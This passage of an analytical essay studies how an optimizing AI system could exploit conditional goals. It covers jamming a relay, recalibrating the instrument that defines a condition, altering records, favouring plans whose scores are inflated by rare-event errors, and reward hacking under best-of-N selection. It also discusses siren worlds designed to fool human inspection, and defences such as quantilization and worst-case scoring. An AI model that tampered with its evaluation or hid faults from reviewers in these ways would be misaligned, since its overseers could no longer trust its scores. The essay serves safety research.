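An intervention that copies one reading onto the other gives a mean of 0.5 whatever the dial's setting. The closest-world account depends on how we measure distance. With ordinary distance, the nearest pair of equal readings is at the midpoint of X and Y, which has a mean of 0.5. If we measure distance between the logarithms of the readings, the nearest pair is at √(XY), which has a mean of 4/9. A system that could choose the measure of distance could therefore change the answer here too.

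### Errors where nobody has looked

Jamming changes the probability of the condition, and the dial changes the convention that settles an ambiguity. A search can also exploit the model's errors about situations that rarely occur. The system can do this without tampering with anything, by choosing plans that its model overrates.

Suppose the model's predictions of the reviewer's score are off by about 2 points on ordinary days, for which it has plenty of data, and by about 10 points after a loss, which nobody has ever seen. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-looking plan's predicted score will be too high by about 6 points on ordinary days and about 32 after a loss. More simulation won't help, since every run uses the same faulty model. The δ/P(E) bound describes the same danger, because an error that is small overall can be large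 within a rare event.

Intervention has a practical advantage here because designers can collect data on forced losses. They can unplug the relay on 100 randomly chosen days without telling the reviewer and record the verdicts. These drills provide much less data about losses that the system learns of, because natural losses may happen in different weather or be caused by an intruder.

### The optimizer's curse

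Rejection adds its own errors, because it estimates each score from a limited number of surviving runs. Suppose the chip discards 1 report in 10,000 and we simulate each plan a million times, so that about 100 runs survive. If we measure the verdict in units of its standard deviation, the standard error of the average is 1/√100 = 0.1. The highest of 1,000 bell-curve errors is, on average, 3.24 standard errors above zero. So if 1,000 plans are equally good, the one with the highest estimate looks, on average, about 0.32 better than it is.

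In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that we should expect this disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favors plans with lucky errors. According to Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected figures, a person choosing among three equally good options should expect the winner to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 standard errors. If the true values are one standard error apart, the expected shortfall is 0.54 standard errors and the person picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard errors apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

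For a conditional goal, the expected overstatement among equally good plans is about

c × σ / √(n × P(E))

where σ is the standard deviation of the verdict, n is the number of runs per plan, and c depends on how many plans we compare. Comparing a million plans instead of 1,000 raises c only from 3.24 to 4.86, and the overstatement from 0.32 to 0.49. Making the condition ten times rarer raises it to about 1.02.

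A search therefore tends to select plans that make the condition rarer. Suppose 500 plans leave the loss rate at 1 in 10,000 and another 500, no better or worse, reduce it to 1 in 100,000. The highest estimate in the first group will be about 0.30 too high, and the highest in the second about 0.96 too high, so the search will almost always pick a plan from the second group. Jamming raises the loss rate instead, but it can also raise a plan's score.

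Overstating the winner's value does no harm if all the plans really are equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing between treatments after an experiment, separates this overstatement from *regret*, the value lost by choosing the wrong option, which depends only on the option chosen. Regret becomes a problem if we add one plan that is truly worth 0.5 and leaves the loss rate at 1 in 10,000. Its estimate will be close to 0.5, so the optimizer will usually choose a worthless plan with an estimate of about 0.96 instead.

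Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods. If the true values of plans vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, we should multiply an estimate with standard error s by

0.2² / (0.2² + s²)

This factor is 0.8 for a plan with 100 surviving runs and about 0.29 for one with 10. The good plan's estimate shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 and the worthless plan's from 0.96 to 0.27, so the good plan now scores higher. The adjustment requires a reasonable idea of how much plans vary. It also corrects only for luck in the sampling, so it wouldn't stop a system from jamming the relay.

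Likelihood weighting largely avoids the sampling problem when the chip is the only cause of losses. Every run then has the same weight, so the estimate uses all million runs and its standard error is 0.001. The advantage shrinks when a few runs have most of the total weight.

### Searching against an imperfect score

Armstrong's argument about *siren worlds* suggests that more accurate sampling won't be enough. He first imagines a hostile AI that designs a future to pass human inspection while hiding something dreadful. But if such futures are possible, a wide enough search will find them even if nobody designs them. Like the marketing worlds described earlier, siren worlds can outrank truly good futures, though they may well be rarer, since they also need machinery to hide their faults.

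This suggests a safe range of search sizes. If one plan in a million is good and one in a trillion is a siren, a random search of ten million plans will almost certainly include a good one and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a siren. With a trillion plans, the chance of including a siren is 63%. Nobody knows the real proportions, so we can't tell from this argument how large the safe range is or whether it exists.

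Experiments with language models provide some evidence about less extreme cases. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N answers, and a *reward model*, which predicts people's preferences, picks the one it scores highest. Researchers often use a separate, usually stronger reward model to stand in for the answers' true quality. They measure the strength of the selection by the *KL divergence* of the selected answers from the language model's ordinary output, usually calculated as log N − (N − 1)/N.

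*APLOT* (2025) tested reward models on 300 prompts unlike those in their training data. When one of the two language models generated the answers, the true scores of the answers selected by several reward models leveled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 19 answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models on 1,000 prompts with up to 405 answers each. Of the three, the standard model gave the highest scores to the answers it selected, but those answers had the lowest true scores.

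Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much search a given amount of data can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters judged pairs of answers, and they trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used the smaller models to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true score that selection achieved grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, only slightly more than the plain logarithm (99.0%) but far more than a straight line (57.1%).

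They explain the pattern with a simple model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gain from selection can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and we know nothing about the rest, so we can't do better than picking the best of the relevant answers we have information about. If p is 1, the second part of the limit allows a gain of 3.3σ with 100 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. With no comparisons, it allows no gain at all.

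This matters for a conditional goal because hardly anybody has data on verdicts after a loss. Verdicts from ordinary days may help, but only as far as the reviewer would behave the same way after a loss. If we applied the model to 100 relevant comparisons and followed its rule of keeping K near log(pM), we would choose from only a few hundred plans. That is a rough extrapolation from text to plans, and none of these experiments involved a hypothetical condition.

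### Why the highest scores matter most

Whether more search helps depends mainly on how accurate the scores are at the very top. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches this conclusion for reward models, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the details for best-of-N. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers whose score is at quantile u, so that u = 0.99 means the score beats 99% of the others. The average quality of the winner is

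V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × uᴺ⁻¹ du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. At N = 64, almost half of the weight is on the top 1% of scores. A reward model can therefore do well on average and still choose badly.

If each score is the true quality plus an independent error, how strongly an extreme score indicates high quality depends on how likely very large errors are. When the errors follow a bell curve, large ones are so rare that an answer with an extreme score is usually very good, so more search keeps helping. When they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the benefit of more search levels off. With still heavier tails, an extreme score is so likely to come from a huge error that it is almost no evidence of quality, and with enough search the winner's average quality eventually returns to that of a random answer.

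If the errors are largest for the worst answers, even normally distributed errors can make selection by score worse than picking at random. In six simulations of this kind, Gui and colleagues found clear declines in four, the largest being 1.94 standard deviations of true quality. In one of those four, the scores still ranked answers with an accuracy of 0.828. Rejection could produce the same pattern if bad plans tend to make the condition rarer, because their estimates would then have the largest errors.

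On real data, Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model with 32 answers per prompt and found few failures, all in code generation. In a separate test with up to 256 answers per mathematics problem, no reward model given both the question and the answer showed a clear decline in accuracy. With a reward model given only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 answers and was about 6 percentage points lower at 256. These results are evidence against the idea that every imperfect score fails quickly under search. But a flaw in the top millionth of scores has almost no effect until the number of candidates approaches a million, so a test with 256 answers can't show that a score will remain reliable in a search over millions of plans.

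Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed score for outcomes. They prove that the designers have to convey at least

(1/α) × D

bits of information about their preferences to keep the agent's expected performance above a safety threshold. Here α is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. D measures how far the threshold is above what the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary goal achieves about 0.001 and α is one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the designers must convey about 4 billion. The number is so large because most of the safe outcomes they describe will turn out to be unattainable, so they have to describe a great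 many.

The theorem assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good gives no information about whether any other is. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which designers can generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but the requirement remains large if whole groups tend to be unattainable. Both versions assume that once the designers' preferences are known, the score gives no further information about the environment. This assumption fails for a conditional goal that refers to a real reviewer, who may know far more than the designers could write down. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out such goals, though it helps explain why designers want them.

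### Settling the rules beforehand

The simplest defense against the dial is to fix the convention before the system acts. Besides choosing a variable or a tolerance, the designers have to specify the state of the device, for example "the device as calibrated on 1 March". If they refer to whatever the device displays, the system can still gain by recalibrating it. Specifying the old calibration prevents this, but it also means that later repairs won't improve the goal.

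A programming language can enforce part of this. *Declarative Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (2023) permits observations of probability zero only as direct comparisons between random variables, on the grounds that an observation should be the result of an experiment, such as a reading on a tape measure. Jacobs points out that languages such as Stan avoid having different observations in different branches by not allowing random branching. These restrictions make some models impossible to write, and they don't prevent jamming, because jamming doesn't exploit an ambiguity.

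Designers could instead set a minimum for P(E). This limits the influence of strange explanations and leaves more surviving runs for rejection sampling. For example, to keep the overstatement below 0.05 with 1,000 plans and a million runs each, P(E) must be at least about 1 in 240. But the event must then actually happen that often, so the relay would lose a report about every eight months.

A minimum on the total probability of a loss can backfire. If the minimum is 1 in 10,000, the honest plan, with a loss rate of one in a million, fails the test, and the plan that jams the relay passes. The system could also get around a requirement that every plan have the same loss rate. It could block the chip's discards on days when the reviewer would reject the plan and jam the relay equally often on days when the reviewer would approve it. The total would stay at one in a million, but the chance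 of approval given a loss would be 100%. The designers therefore have to prevent the system from tampering with the cause of the losses, as well as check how often losses happen.

### Taking the worst case

If designers can't decide among several readings, they can score each plan by the lowest value any reading gives it. Jamming the relay would then gain nothing, because the forced reading still gives 50%.

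With the original reservoir numbers, holding the water scores about 55 if the system learns of the loss and 89 if somebody forces it, while releasing the water scores about 70 and 60. The system releases the water because the worst case for releasing is 60, compared with 55 for holding. If the designers meant a forced loss, this caution lowers the score by 29 points.

The set of readings also has to be small. For the two gauges, if we include only the difference and the ratio, releasing has a worst case of 50 and the system holds the water. If we include every window w, the mean of X can be as close to zero as we like. Releasing then has a worst case of zero, however the reviewer scales its score, and the system always holds the water. A similar problem arises when causal models that fit every experiment disagree completely about what one particular reviewer would have decided. Every plan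 can then have a worst case of zero, so the system cannot rank them. Altering the records also still works, since it raises the score under every reading.

### Searching less

A *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a *base distribution*, such as the actions a person might take, by score and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the method's main guarantee: the expected harm from using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from using the base distribution, because restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q.

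Suppose one in a million of the plans a human engineer would draw up jams the relay. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of plans would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan, even if jamming earned the highest score, in which case a maximizer would always choose it. The risk grows with repetition, though. At 1 in 10,000 a day, the chance of choosing at least one such plan in ten years is about 31%.

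The quantilizer also gives up some of the benefits of search. If honest plans' scores follow a bell curve, picking from the top 10% gains 1.75 standard deviations on average, and picking from the top 1% gains 2.67. The best of a million plans would gain 4.86. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% adds less than one standard deviation but makes the limit on expected harm ten times higher. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q can seem to improve results until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A quantilizer that designs a successor also has no special reason to make it a quantilizer.

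MIRI acknowledges in its post that the method depends heavily on the base distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses exact calculations on five possible outputs to show why limiting a search may not be enough. When the scoring error favors rare, poor outputs, a flexible search raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. A more restricted search ends at 0.60. But when the error favors an output that is already common, even the restricted search reaches a true reward of 0.04 while its score is 0.87. If engineers often draw up plans that the reviewer overrates, a quantilizer will often choose them too.

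Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines the worst case for quantilization. The paper assumes that an action's true value is its score plus a hidden part, and that we know only that human demonstrations do reasonably well on the hidden part. If the hidden part can be very bad but has a limit on how good it can be, some quantilizer has the best guarantee. If there is a limit only on how bad it can be, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the demonstrations or maximizing the score. Without any limits, only imitation has a guarantee, so insisting on a worst-case guarantee can mean giving up optimization.

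Carey also compared the methods on three simulated tasks, using 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per task. The quantilizers did better than a maximizer on all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only at moving a hopping robot, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. On the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball, they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task for which they had a theoretical guarantee. These tests are small, but they suggest that choosing the right amount of search is difficult in practice.

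### The accounts side by side

The comparison below assumes that the designers have protected the reviewer and the records, since tampering with either works under every account.

| Account | Defined at probability zero? | Convention it depends on | What an optimizer can move | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of E (ratio formula) | No, it gives 0/0 | How broadly to define E | How often E happens, and on which days | A protected random cause that is common enough to outweigh its rivals |
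| Disintegration | Yes, but a single value also needs a rule such as continuity | Which variable describes E | The instrument or scale behind the variable | Fix the variable and the instrument beforehand |
| Rejection | No, no run ever survives | The tolerance, and how to count runs that hang | How often E happens, and the sampling error | A protected cause, a minimum number of surviving runs and Bayesian adjustment |
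| Likelihood weighting | Yes, using densities | Units and interval widths | How often E happens, and any units or widths it can set | A protected cause, and one fixed record for every run |
| Intervention | Yes | The causal model and which variable to set | Errors about what follows from E | Unannounced drills and limited search |
| Closest world | Yes, if a ranking of worlds exists | What counts as similar | The ranking, if it depends on anything the system controls | Fix a ranking that keeps the past unchanged |
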